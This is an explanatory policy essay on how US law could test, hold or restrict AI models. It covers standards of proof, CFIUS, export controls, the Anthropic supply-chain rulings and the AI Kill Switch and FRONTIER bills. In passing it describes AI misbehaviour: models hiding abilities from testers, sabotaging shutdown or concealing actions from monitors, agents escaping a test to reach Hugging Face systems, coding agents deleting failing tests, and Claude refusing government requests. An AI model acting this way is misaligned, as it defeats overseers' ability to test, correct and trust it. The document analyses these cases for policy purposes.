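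The older legal standards fit this pattern. A threshold of 90% for a criminal conviction makes sense if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A threshold of 50% makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. In *Addington*, the Court gave much the same reason for using the preponderance-of-the-evidence standard in disputes over money, where the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally.

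The 2.4% figure assumes that a month's delay would prevent all the harm. If it prevented only a tenth, it would save $2 billion rather than $20 billion, and the break-even probability would rise to 20%. A government can therefore justify a short hold on little evidence only if somebody uses the time to reduce the harm, for example by blocking a jailbreak or repairing the software the model could be used to attack.

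### Matching the proof to the response

A government could use these levels to build a graded scheme. As an illustration, it might have three steps:

- With reasonable suspicion, officials could demand access to a model and test it.
- With probable cause to believe that the model gives attackers serious new help, they could hold it for up to 30 days.
- For a lasting restriction, they would have to show at a hearing that the danger was at least more likely than not.

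Models above a published compute threshold would get routine tests anyway, as in *Camara*, so officials would need suspicion only to test smaller ones. More levels of proof might not help. The legal scholar Clermont observes in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that standards of proof at trial could have formed a continuum but in practice divide into three. Judges can't agree on what two degrees of confidence mean, so officials are unlikely to distinguish ten when judging a model's danger.

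Suppose a university laboratory reports that a small model can write working attacks on the controllers of water pumps. The report is detailed and the laboratory is respected, so officials demand access to the model. Within a week, government testers reproduce the attack in eight of ten attempts, and they never succeed with any other available tool. These results are a good basis for a 30-day hold, during which the developer tries to block the attack and the pump manufacturer works on a fix. The hold ends if both succeed, but if both fail, the government must prove its case for a longer restriction.

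Under this scheme, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would easily have justified testing. Amazon was a named, expert source, and it described a bypass that others could reproduce. But to hold the model, officials would also have needed evidence of uplift, which Anthropic disputed.

A developer has a good case for a higher standard of proof if a lasting ban would do much more damage than the model could, because the break-even probability then rises above 50%. The Court required clear and convincing evidence in *Addington* because a man stood to lose his freedom indefinitely, whereas a company stands to lose mostly money, for which American courts usually accept a preponderance of the evidence. But the company's customers may lose more than money, especially if hospitals rely on the model to find flaws in their systems.

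### When the imagined harm is enormous

Like the *Dennis* formula, this one justifies almost any restriction if the imagined harm is large enough. If *H* is $20 trillion, the break-even probability for a month's delay falls to about 1 in 40,000. Testers would need to see a model fail at a dangerous task about 120,000 times in a row just to show that it succeeds at that one task less than once in 40,000 attempts.

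A government therefore needs a minimum of actual evidence that doesn't fall as the imagined harm grows. Under *Gates*, a sworn belief isn't enough without facts that somebody else can assess. This suggests that the minimum might be one specific fact about the model in question, such as a test result, a reproducible jailbreak or a real incident.

Under this minimum, a government will sometimes release a model that it would have held under the formula, because a danger that nobody has seen before may leave no evidence until it is too late. Routine testing reduces this risk because officials can start it without any evidence. It wouldn't catch a model that hid its abilities from the testers, but signs that a model was deliberately failing its tests would themselves be specific facts and a good reason to hold it while testers investigated.

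### Facts and forecasts

A search warrant, like a murder trial, concerns something that is already true or false, such as whether the drugs in *Gates* were in the house. An official who holds back a model, however, is mostly making a forecast.

Courts sometimes have to predict whether someone will be dangerous, as in *Addington*. Frank Addington's mother asked Texas to commit him to a mental hospital. He admitted that he was mentally ill and didn't dispute the state's evidence, which included threats against his parents and assaults in hospital. He denied only that he was probably dangerous. The justices doubted that a state could ever prove this beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatrists have to interpret the facts and are often unsure. But they thought a mere preponderance of the evidence gave him too little protection, so they required clear and convincing evidence. They were also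 somewhat reassured that doctors would keep observing him and could correct a mistake.

The comparison is of limited help to governments because Addington had a record of violence and a new model has no record outside the laboratory. But testers can often prove to a high standard that a model has a certain ability, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra in UK AISI's hardest simulation. Officials then only have to forecast its use against real targets.

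For a lasting restriction, a government could require clear and convincing evidence that the model has the dangerous ability, but only a preponderance of the evidence for the forecast that it will be misused to cause serious harm. Officials would have to explain the forecast openly, including who might misuse the model and why existing defences wouldn't stop them. They would still sometimes be wrong, but they couldn't use uncertainty about the future to excuse weak evidence about the model.

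### Holds that never end

Temporary restrictions can also become permanent, because an official who has restricted a model may fear being blamed if they lift the restriction and something goes wrong.

The formula can make this worse if officials apply it carelessly. After the first month, an official using the invented figures can again compare the $0.5 billion cost of another month's delay with $20 billion of harm. He gets 2.4% again, so he extends the hold. If he does this every month, the delays will have cost $20 billion after 40 months. His mistake is counting the same harm 40 times when he can prevent it only once.

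One remedy is to count the cost of the whole hold. On the same figures, a four-month hold costs $2 billion and has a break-even probability of about 9%, while a one-year hold costs $6 billion and has a break-even probability of about 23%. A government could therefore demand better evidence for each extension. This seems reasonable, because officials will have had more time to test the model. If several months of testing have found nothing new, the danger is probably less likely too.

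### Who has to prove it

The *burden of proof* determines who has to meet the standard of proof, and it matters most when the evidence is thin. When testers finish and still can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it can be sold if the state bears the burden, but not if the developer does.

Supporters of stricter regulation often point to aviation and medicines, where a manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator before selling its product. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, but he describes the burden of proof in two ways. He writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which seems to require the developer to prove that its model is safe. His more detailed outline would let the government block a model after a finding that it presents "unacceptable risks", which seems to require the state to prove that the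 model is dangerous. If a model's test results were inconclusive, the government could block it under the first standard but have to allow it under the second.

Putting the burden of proof on the manufacturer works fairly well in aviation because the manufacturer knows what it has to prove. Written standards cover an aircraft's structure and engines, and engineers understand well how aircraft fail. A medicine has a stated dose and purpose, so a company can test it on people with the relevant disease. But a general-purpose AI model has millions of uses, and there is no agreed standard for how safe it must be. If the developer had to carry the whole burden, it would have to disprove an endless list of dangers, and an official could block any model by adding another danger to the list.

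The burden of proof can also delay useful products. Amodei notes that a medicine typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems. He wants regulators to be less sceptical of medicines developed with AI. Most AI models would be obsolete after a seven-year wait for approval.

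If the state had the whole burden of proof, a developer would have little reason to look for dangers in its own model. Testers need the developer's cooperation, and the developer usually knows far more about the model than they do. If the developer ran few tests and answered questions slowly, officials might run out of time before they had evidence to show a court.

Dividing the burden of proof would avoid the worst of both problems. The developer would have to supply the model, its own test results and enough computing power for the government's tests, and the government could block the model's release until it did. The government would then have to show that the model had a dangerous ability. If it succeeded, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked, since it built them and can measure how often they fail. The government would also need a deadline after which the developer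 could release the model. Otherwise it could keep any model off the market by never finishing its tests.

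## How do other security laws work without a definition?

The United States already reviews foreign takeovers of American businesses for national security risks, and presidents have used this scheme since 1988 without a definition of "national security". A company hands over information, officials work to a deadline, and the President needs evidence before he can refuse a takeover. Officials also restrict exports, foreign technology and government suppliers under terms that are just as open-ended.

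### Screening foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews deals that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business, and some smaller investments. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and other departments and White House offices vote. Under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, "national security" includes "homeland security" and its application to critical infrastructure, but Congress did not define the term further. The section lists factors to consider, such as defence production and critical technologies. The list ends with "such other factors as the President or the Committee may determine to be appropriate".

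Congress was stricter about proof. The President may block a deal only if "credible evidence" leads him to believe that the buyer "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". He must also judge that other laws don't give him adequate power to handle the problem.

This wording requires real evidence but doesn't require the harm to be likely. Suppose a buyer has promised to give a foreign intelligence service the customer records of the company it wants to buy. A copy of that promise would be credible evidence even if there were only a one-in-five chance that the buyer would keep the promise.

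The Committee's regulations divide the risk into three parts:

- The threat is the buyer's "intent and capability" to harm national security.
- The vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the American business leaves national security open to harm.
- The consequence is what could reasonably follow if the buyer exploited that weakness.

The Committee has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation, after which the President has 15 days to decide. Most deals go through, some with conditions such as keeping foreign staff away from sensitive data. Presidents have formally blocked only about a dozen since 1990, but the Committee stops more than that because buyers usually withdraw once they learn that it will object.

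### The same analysis for an AI model

Suppose a developer plans to offer a hosted model that can find and exploit flaws in railway signalling software. Officials would first ask who might misuse it. A hostile state's hackers may want to disrupt American railways, but they can probably do so without the model. A ransomware gang has the motive but lacks the skill, so the model would help it much more.

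The vulnerability depends on the railways. If most of them connect their signalling to the internet and take a year to install fixes, the gang has plenty of targets. The consequence depends on the type of flaw. Signals normally turn red when they fail, so most successful attacks would strand trains. A flaw that let an attacker turn a red signal green could kill hundreds of people.

If testers found only flaws that strand trains, officials could reasonably allow the release on two conditions. The developer would check the identity of anyone using the model for signalling work, which reduces the threat, and it would give the railways a month's head start on repairs, which reduces the vulnerability. If testers found a flaw that turned signals green, officials would have a good case for holding the model until the railways had fixed it.

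A working attack that testers had reproduced, together with a record of gangs extorting money from transport companies, would be credible evidence, but a general belief that models are becoming more dangerous would not be.

The method works better for a takeover than for an AI model. A takeover has a named buyer, and intelligence agencies can find out who owns the buyer and what it did with the last company it bought. A public model has millions of users whom nobody has investigated, so officials can only describe the types of people who might misuse it. "Intent" also fits poorly when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone asking it to, but officials could instead use tests of what models tend to do.

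### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought several companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. The sites were near restricted airspace used by the US Navy, as LexBlog recounts. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. He wrote in the order, using the statute's words, that there was credible evidence that Ralls might threaten national security, but he didn't describe the evidence.

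Ralls sued, although Congress had provided that the President's actions and findings under section 721 "shall not be subject to judicial review". In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that this clause didn't prevent a claim about unfair procedure. But she dismissed the claim because she thought Ralls had lost no protected property and had in any case received a fair enough process.

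The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, reversed her decision in July 2014. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the court held that the government owed Ralls notice of its decision, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to reply, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. The government could keep classified evidence secret. This was still a real change, because the government had typically shared nothing, according to another law firm, Morgan Lewis.

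The President still decided whether the wind farms were a danger, and no court would review that judgment. He could read Ralls's reply, disagree and order the sale again. But the right to reply has some value, because officials who have to show their evidence are more likely to check it first.

The ruling involved a purchase that Ralls reported to the Committee only after completing it. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) pointed out that most buyers notify the Committee before completing a deal, when their property rights are still contingent, so the ruling's effect on them was unclear. If courts treated AI models the same way, a developer that consulted officials before a launch might have a weaker right to a hearing than one that launched first.

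### Letters that restrict one exporter

Export controls combine rules with standards. The Commerce Department publishes long lists of products that need a licence, often with exact technical specifications. It can also restrict a product that isn't on the lists by sending an individual company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for it. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the department sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 about exports to China. Officials can issue these letters quickly because they don't have to write a general rule or consult the public.

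The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 probably relied on section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which its reported wording closely matches. Under that section, officials can require a licence "by specific notice" if there is an "unacceptable risk" that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. The regulations don't specify how large a risk must be to count as unacceptable.

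The directive's weakest point may have been the word "export". Someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers but never the model. In 2009 the department advised that its regulations did not cover a service that only provides computing capacity over the internet. The government could reply that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, but that would support restricting some answers rather than all access.

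Anthropic negotiated with the department instead of suing, so no court settled the question in its case. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access, but the department lifted the controls within days. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also get faster results by cooperating than by suing. That is probably good advice for a client, especially because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. But if every company follows it, judges will never decide what the power covers.

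Export law also offers little help with open-weight models. The regulations generally don't apply to published software or technology, so officials would have to act before the developer released the weights.

### Emergencies and foreign adversaries

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the President can freeze property and block transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. He must first declare a national emergency, and the threat must come "in whole or substantial part" from outside the United States. President Carter declared the first such emergency in 1979, when Iran was holding American hostages. Presidents were still renewing that emergency 45 years later, though a threat that has lasted so long is hard to call unusual.

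Judges have rarely questioned whether a threat is extraordinary enough, but they have been more willing to enforce limits on the President's response. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not authorise tariffs. In 2020 judges blocked Trump's emergency orders against the video app TikTok, partly because Congress had exempted "informational materials" from the Act. A developer could argue that a language model's answers are exempt too.

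President Trump used the Act in 2019 to issue an order on information technology from *foreign adversaries*, which include the governments of China and Russia. The Commerce Department can prohibit Americans from dealing in such technology if it poses an "undue risk" of sabotage, or of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy. The department can also act if the technology "otherwise poses an unacceptable risk" to national security or to Americans' safety, which is broad enough to make the earlier grounds almost unnecessary.

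The department first used these rules to ban a company's products in 2024, when it prohibited antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. It sent Kaspersky a provisional decision, considered the company's reply and published its final reasons. Anthropic received no provisional decision, chance to reply or published reasons before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directive took effect, even though the trigger was about equally vague in both cases.

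Officials could use the same rules to stop American businesses from using a Chinese model such as Kimi K3. Such a ban would protect a hospital that was about to install the model, but it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded it.

### When the supplier is the risk

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons tested how closely judges will examine a security finding. The department had insisted on "all lawful uses" of Claude. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company had to challenge each designation in a separate court.

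In this dispute, the department feared that its supplier, Anthropic, might make Claude fail or refuse at a bad moment. Nobody claimed that Claude was too dangerous for the public.

Section 3252 of the US military code defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national-security system. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set aside Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk under this statute. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly argued about the terms of a contract.

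Lin also examined the evidence closely. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed, and the government didn't contradict, that it couldn't access or shut down a model once the department had it, and that the department and its contractors tested every new version.

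The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that this didn't meet the definition even with "maximum deference" to the government. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing beforehand.

Hegseth also had to determine that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. He stated that they were not, but Lin found no evidence that anyone had considered an alternative, such as ending the contract. The government also undercut its claim when, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Anthropic's chief executive a draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

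In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Hegseth's other designation on 25 September under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, under this statute, the risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the definition depended on what Anthropic did, not why.

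The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's decision, because she applied a narrower definition. The judges also differed in how much benefit of the doubt they gave the government. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the department's fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He pointed to tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Lin had looked at one such episode, in which a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. She noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested malice.

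The courts also disagreed about procedure. Lin refused to treat the government's mistakes as harmless, because Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" his decision, according to Anthropic's petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The majority's reasoning favors stubborn officials, because it excuses them from hearings that wouldn't have changed their minds.

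War also made the D.C. Circuit more cautious. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An official defending an order to hold back an AI model would probably make the same comparison, but it would be less persuasive if millions of users had also lost the model.

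Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national-security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the department and argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He agrees, though, that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security".

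Thayer has a point about the military's needs, since a commander can't rely on a system that may refuse an order. But that is a reason to buy a different product, which both sides agreed the department could do. On the majority's reading, a company that builds a speed limiter into its trucks might also be "manipulating" them, though few people would call that company a security risk, even if the army wanted faster trucks.

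On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the petition was still pending when he wrote.

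### Workable, and easy to stretch

CFIUS reviews hundreds of filings a year, and foreign companies still invest in the United States. Leaving "national security" undefined has let the Committee adapt to dangers that a fixed list from 1988 would have missed. It once mainly reviewed purchases of defence suppliers, but by the 2010s it was also examining who could obtain Americans' personal data. In 2022 President Biden directed it to consider artificial intelligence among other technologies.

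The same openness has let presidents make decisions that are hard to explain by security alone. In January 2025 Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel, although Japan is a close ally. Critics suspected he wanted to please the steelworkers' union, which opposed the deal. Five months later Trump allowed the purchase after the companies signed a security agreement and gave the government a "golden share" with special powers. In August 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell restricted chips to China if it paid the US government 15% of the revenue, although the payment wouldn't reduce any risk of the chips helping the Chinese army.

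Outsiders also learn little from past cases because the Committee keeps its files confidential. A company can't easily look up why an earlier buyer failed to get approval, so decisions may become hardly more predictable as cases accumulate. Lawyers who handle many cases do learn the Committee's habits, which helps clients who can afford to hire them.

Deadlines and a careful risk analysis make it harder for officials to act overnight on a rumour, as the government could with an export letter, but the US Steel case shows that they won't stop a president who wants a particular answer. Careful wording of the other terms in a law also helps. Anthropic won under a definition containing "adversary" and "subvert", and lost under one containing "any person" and "manipulate". Congress could therefore leave "national security" undefined in a law on AI models and still limit officials by specifying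 whose conduct counts and what kind.

### No law for a release at home

Congress wrote none of these laws to cover an American company releasing its own model to Americans. CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investor, and export controls apply only to exports. Emergency powers require a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and the technology rules require a foreign adversary. The supply-chain statutes cover what the government and its contractors buy, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling doesn't stop the public from using Claude.

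Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the June order on frontier models relied on no statute. The essay argues that courts would immediately have blocked a compulsory licensing scheme created without statutory authority.

The export letter of 12 June affected Americans only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, so a similar letter might not affect Americans.

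## Who should decide, and who should check the decision?

Congress would have to pass a new law to give officials clear power to stop an American company from releasing its own model in the United States. That law would probably contain another vague threshold, and its effect would depend largely on who applied the threshold and who could correct a mistake.

The vaguer the threshold for "unacceptable risk", the more a government has to rely on procedure, because two careful officials could read the same test report and disagree. An outsider can check how an official reached the finding, including whether the official had evidence about this model and heard the developer's side, even though the finding itself can't be checked the way a speeding fine can.

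In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials may reasonably review powerful models before release. She argues that the difference between a governance process and "a reservation of discretion" is largely procedural. She is partly right. Procedure can't supply missing evidence, and the US Steel case suggests that a president can follow every step and still decide for political reasons. But good procedure makes a bad decision easier to notice and reverse.

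### The pause in CAISI's reports

In June 2026, American officials disagreed about who should judge AI models. Days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

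CAISI kept testing models for other agencies, but it was losing influence. The White House had told it to take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A national-security memo that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI. In April, CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, had been in the job only a few days when the White House asked for their resignation. Some officials blamed the request on the administration's feud with Anthropic.

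Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluating models. There is a good case for that. A public report that a model can break into a particular kind of network may help attackers choose their tools, and security agencies know more than a civilian unit about what attackers can already do.

Other officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI sided with CAISI, which it said could do sophisticated testing and had good relationships with the leading companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worried instead that overzealous testing would slow the release of models, no matter who ran the tests.

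The security argument justifies keeping some details secret, such as the code for a working attack, but not stopping the reports altogether. UK AISI belongs to a government with secrets of its own, yet it has published how often Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its simulated networks. OpenAI's support for CAISI isn't strong evidence, since a company may prefer a tester it knows well to an intelligence agency that might delay its launches.

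The pause was not complete, because CAISI published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But the public knows CAISI's view of Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic's summary. If CAISI had been free to publish that view in June, it could have confirmed or corrected Anthropic's summary, and everyone could have judged Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directive on better evidence.

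### Five possible deciders

A government needs someone to test the model, someone to decide what the results justify, and someone with the power to overturn that decision, but these can be different bodies. Under the June order, the NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to this arrangement because no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake.

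An intelligence agency has secret knowledge that other testers lack. The NSA may know which water systems a foreign service has already entered and which tools that service used, so it is well placed to judge how much a new model would add to the service's abilities. But the NSA can't publish most of what it knows, and it isn't neutral, because it collects intelligence by breaking into foreign networks and can benefit from flaws that nobody repairs. It also has no particular expertise in pathogens.

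A civilian testing body can publish its methods and let other researchers check its results, but it can also be weak. Experts consider CAISI underfunded compared with similar groups abroad, and a few officials could silence it without asking Congress. UK AISI has published more freely but cannot block a model. This limit may help it, because developers give it early access voluntarily and might share less with a tester that could ban their product.

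A homeland-security department is familiar with the likely victims of an attack. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps hospitals, power companies and water utilities defend their computers. The Secretary could order a developer to restrict a model and could warn the utilities on the same day. But the agency mainly defends networks rather than testing models, and the Secretary is a political appointee.

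Licensed private evaluators could add staff and expertise that the government lacks. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire one to report on them at least every six months. The evaluator would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgment is political as well as technical, so a private firm is a strange choice to make it.

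An evaluator might go easy on the company that pays it. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules. It would also require the Commerce Department to revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had flagged the problem and the developer had ignored it. But the bill also protects evaluators from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a careless evaluator could lose its licence but would be unlikely to owe much in damages.

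The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres instead, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. But the Defense Department would choose the centres under this proposal, and Anthropic could hardly regard them as neutral while fighting the department in court.

A court is the most independent of the five. Judges don't usually know how to test a model, but they can tell whether an official has produced any evidence, as Judge Lin did when she found that a four-page memo didn't support Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Courts are too slow to follow every launch, but a judge could approve an emergency order in a day or two, as judges do with search warrants, and hear the developer's side soon afterwards.

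These weaknesses are a reason to split the work. A civilian body could run the tests and publish the results, while the NSA supplied classified information about attackers. A named official could then make the decision and defend it before Congress and a judge. Some of them would disagree, which is useful because in June one official's view was enough to take two models away from the public.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

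The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act wrote of systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" in the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The bill's text is much narrower. The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
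- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Most of these are facts that an investigator can check. But "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" is very broad. A programming agent that deletes a failing test instead of repairing the program arguably has such a goal, and AI agents do this fairly often. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which might mean no order in the case of the programming agent.

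The bill would do little about a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident. It wouldn't have covered the jailbreak of Fable 5, because nobody had reported the model doing anything on the list. It might not even have covered the Hugging Face breach that prompted it, because incidents during structured testing don't count. Anadolu Agency made this point when Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill. A lawyer for the government could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face's systems.

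A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. No answer from the Secretary within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a shutdown could continue until the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

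### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model before anything had gone wrong, if he found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines that phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which apparently doesn't require the harm itself to be near. A model that might help somebody make a pathogen in five years arguably presents a risk today.

The bill's procedure is much better than its trigger. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. He must normally have given the developer a chance to fix the problem first, or explain in writing why there was no time. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence", a term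 the bill doesn't define, supports the order.

The provisional order lapses by 15 April. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order before then, giving the facts and his main reasons in writing. That order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order must also state what would cause him to lift it.

However, no court could review a provisional order on ordinary grounds until the Secretary had issued a final one. If he let the provisional order lapse instead, it seems that no court ever could. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar restriction could begin and end without a judge reviewing it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority under it is unconstitutional, but that might not help a company that thought he was punishing it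 for criticising the president.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause seems aimed at actions like the June directive, but an official could avoid it by giving another reason. Lutnick's stated concern was that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a court might not treat that as an imminent catastrophic risk.

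### Other proposals, and where the bills stand

Amodei wants third parties to test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be government agencies or private organisations that the government had authorised. The government could block a model only over one of these four dangers, which would stop an official from blocking a chatbot because he disliked its politics. Amodei also asks for "protective measures" against political favouritism, but his essay doesn't specify them.

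The Center for American Progress concedes that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, but would subject that power to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would apply whatever legal authority the president used, so an official couldn't escape them by relying on export law. That would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause.

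| Proposal | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | Response | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred | Not specified | Homeland Security Secretary | Proportionate steps up to a shutdown, with no expiry date | The same Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | "Adequate evidence" at a hearing | Commerce Secretary | Restriction for up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | A departmental hearing, then a federal court after a final order |
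| Anthropic's plan, as described by Amodei | "Unacceptable risks" in four areas | A third party's assessment | The government | Blocking or deterring deployment | Unspecified protections against favouritism |
| Center for American Progress | Not specified | Not specified | The president | Temporary restriction | Courts, and possibly Congress |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It also faced a White House that had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

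None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January. The House had sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

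Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and on 19 November she published an outline but not the full text. The new version would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, and would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't yet agreed to the changes.

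Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the chances of a stricter bill. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass by early January, and Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects more proposals but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

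### Objections to a power to stop models

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. This does happen in regulated industries. But competition hadn't produced very high standards either, at least on paper, as SaferAI's low marks for developers' safety frameworks showed. The objection also applies mainly to compulsory tests and audits, because a power to stop one dangerous model doesn't set a minimum standard for other companies.

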